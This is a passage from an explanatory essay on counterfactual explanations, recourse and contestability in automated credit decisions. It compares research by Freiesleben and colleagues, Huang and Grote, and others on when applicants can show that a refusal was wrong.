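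Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, tried to build fairness into the search for counterfactuals. They distinguish individual fairness, where similar people receive similar counterfactuals, from group fairness, where protected groups have equal opportunities for recourse. Their program uses reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and reward, to find up to five changes that each work for many people. It earns rewards for keeping the groups' success rates close, for offering each group the same number of effective changes, or for both. A change is effective for a group if it would alter the decision for more than 60% of the group's members.

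The program was tested on data about income, criminal justice and Alzheimer's disease. On the income data, at least 96.8% of each group had a change that worked, and the groups differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The Alzheimer's data were harder. When the program optimized only for an equal number of choices, it found a working change for 61.6% of one group and 61.1% of the other. When it also let each person choose the closest change, those figures rose to 85% and 86%. Equality alone is a poor measure of success, because the first result is nearly equal but leaves more than a third of each group without recourse.

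A more serious weakness is the researchers' choice of features to treat as actionable. In the Alzheimer's data these are mainly scores from clinical assessments, and raising a score does not cure the disease. In the criminal justice data they include a person's age at their latest arrest, which could only change through another arrest. The study also measures effort by distance, so it cannot detect when the same change is harder for one group. Its results show that a program can equalise calculated success rates, but not that recourse would be equally easy for the people concerned.

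### When a refusal is wrong

Contestation raises a different question, since the applicant wants to show that the bank should have approved the original application. Freiesleben and colleagues first define what a correct decision would be:

- **A normatively correct decision** matches the fact that the bank cares about. The bank approves people who would repay and refuses people who would not.
- **An epistemically correct decision** matches what the person's true features justify. The bank approves if the true probability of repayment for people with those features is above a limit that the bank has chosen.
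- **The actual decision** depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the bank's file, and either may be wrong.

"Normative" here refers to the bank's own principles, which may be open to moral criticism. Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85% of people with a certain income, debt and credit history repay. Approving all of them is epistemically correct, although 15% of the approvals will turn out normatively incorrect.

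From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability. The strongest grounds for reversing a decision come first.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether this person would repay | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what this person's true features justify | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
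| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

### Errors somewhere nearby

An explanation describes only what the model does, so to recognize a mistake the applicant also needs some idea of what the model *should* do. For counterfactuals, Freiesleben and colleagues consider the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision.

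Their counterexample uses a single feature between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals the feature, so it is 20% at 0.2 and 60% at 0.6, and the bank should approve people above 0.5. A faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, and the counterfactual shows that it would have approved them at 0.26. The two cases are similar enough that they should get the same decision, so the counterfactual exposes a real fault. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal at 0.2 was correct.

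LIME has a similar limit. At 0.6, it would reveal that the faulty model's estimates fall as the feature rises, although the true probability goes up. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. Anchors can conflict with intuitions about sufficient reasons. At 0.55, an anchor would show that the model approves everyone from 0.25 to 0.75, which is wrong for those below 0.5 but right for the person who asked.

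Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in real German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The example does not show which of the two decisions was wrong, though it seems absurd that asking for more money should help. The tree was also unusually inaccurate, as it was right in 68% of cases and approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

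Another difficulty is that a bank can be right to decide two nearly identical cases differently. At the invented bank, an applicant with an income of £42,000, debts of £5,000 and four years of credit history scores 44, and would get the loan with £1,000 more income. The bank may have made no mistake in either case, because every threshold separates some people who are almost alike. If similar people always had to get the same decision, a chain of small steps would force the bank to treat everyone alike. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that sharp differences can be justified, as between applicants aged 17 and 18, and their theorem covers only cases where the intuition that two similar people should get the same decision is correct. An applicant will rarely be able to prove that it is. The original applicant cannot make this argument at all, because the counterfactual income of £43,000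 is not close to the actual income of £30,000.

### Three stronger kinds of evidence

The first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues propose is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. If approval is right, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 40 are wrong. Either way, the bank's procedure had at least a 40% chance of deciding wrongly about this applicant.

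The disagreement between the models is a good reason to distrust the refusal, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. If the applicant would have been a bad risk, the bank happened to use one of the 60 models that were right. The disagreement therefore supports review by a person more strongly than automatic approval. It also casts doubt on approvals, though borrowers are unlikely to challenge those.

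Incorrect data give an applicant a stronger ground for challenging a decision. For the applicant whose debts of £3,000 appear in the file as £13,000, correcting the figure raises the score from 26 to 46. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal that depends on such an error is epistemically incorrect if the model itself is correct, and a bank that relies on the model can hardly dispute that it is. They recommend that people be able to see the data used about them and test a limited number of alternative inputs ("what-if" access).

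The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce notes and earlier drafts. The refused applicant might show ten years of punctual rent payments, which the bank's formula does not include. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. But real predictions are not the best possible, and the bank has no formula for how much ten years of rent should count. The applicant and a member of staff would have to negotiate, which takes time and favours people who argue well.

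### Letting applicants question the model

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They require less evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. The evidence only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, even if it is too weak to overturn the decision.

Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for an applicant to demand a review. This counterfactual is useless for recourse because nobody can act on it. A search for the smallest actionable change would therefore never return it. For this reason, they argue that people should be able to rely on *any* counterfactual that involves an inadmissible feature, even if a smaller change would also have altered the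 decision.

A model might still refuse an applicant if only their race or only their gender were different, but approve them if both were. Every combination of such features therefore needs its own check, which is laborious. If each feature has two values, two features require three checks and ten require 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also help somewhat when a generally accurate model is wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause *too much* iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. He can only use this to challenge the prediction if he has the relevant medical knowledge.

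Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. The applicant with the wrong debt figure would discover the mistake if told "With debts of £3,500, you would have got the loan", because her real debts are lower than that. But the bank's program might give a counterfactual that mentions only income, in which case she would miss the error. It is easier and more reliable for the bank to show applicants their data and ask whether the data are correct.

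Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model. This prevents the bank from choosing only counterfactuals that suit it, and lets people use what they know about their own lives. The limit protects private data and makes the model harder to reconstruct, especially if the bank answers only "approve" or "refuse" without giving scores. People may still waste their questions because they do not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge. They accept that this removes much of the cost advantage of counterfactuals.

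A bank may also resist a challenge. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research on dozens of real disputes in which operators denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed. Diakopoulos adds that a person can dispute either the facts behind a decision or the policy meant to justify it, and that groups can usually gather more information and keep up pressure for longer than individuals. Refused applicants could, for instance, divide the questions about race and gender among themselves.

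### What the original claim keeps

Despite their different conclusions, both papers find that a counterfactual chosen by the bank's program is a poor way to discover a mistake, and both recommend that people check their data and question the model a limited number of times. They differ mainly in the standard of proof they require. The decision tree refused the applicant at 1,344 but would have approved them at 1,382. This does not prove that the refusal was wrong, so Freiesleben and colleagues would not reverse it on that ground, but by Huang and Grote's lower standard it could reasonably start a review. The papers also cover different grounds for challenging a decision, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination.

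Wachter and colleagues claimed only that counterfactuals "could be helpful for contesting decisions", and this claim still holds. In their own experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for both black students changed race, which is the kind of evidence that Huang and Grote consider most powerful. The criticism refutes the stronger claim that one automatically chosen counterfactual is enough to contest a decision.

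Freiesleben and colleagues present what-if access as an alternative to standard explanations, but its answers are often counterfactuals themselves, such as "With debts of £3,000, you would have got the loan." For recourse, the program chooses the change by looking for a small one that the applicant could make. To contest the refusal, the applicant chooses the change, entering the correct debt figure and supplying a bank statement to prove it.
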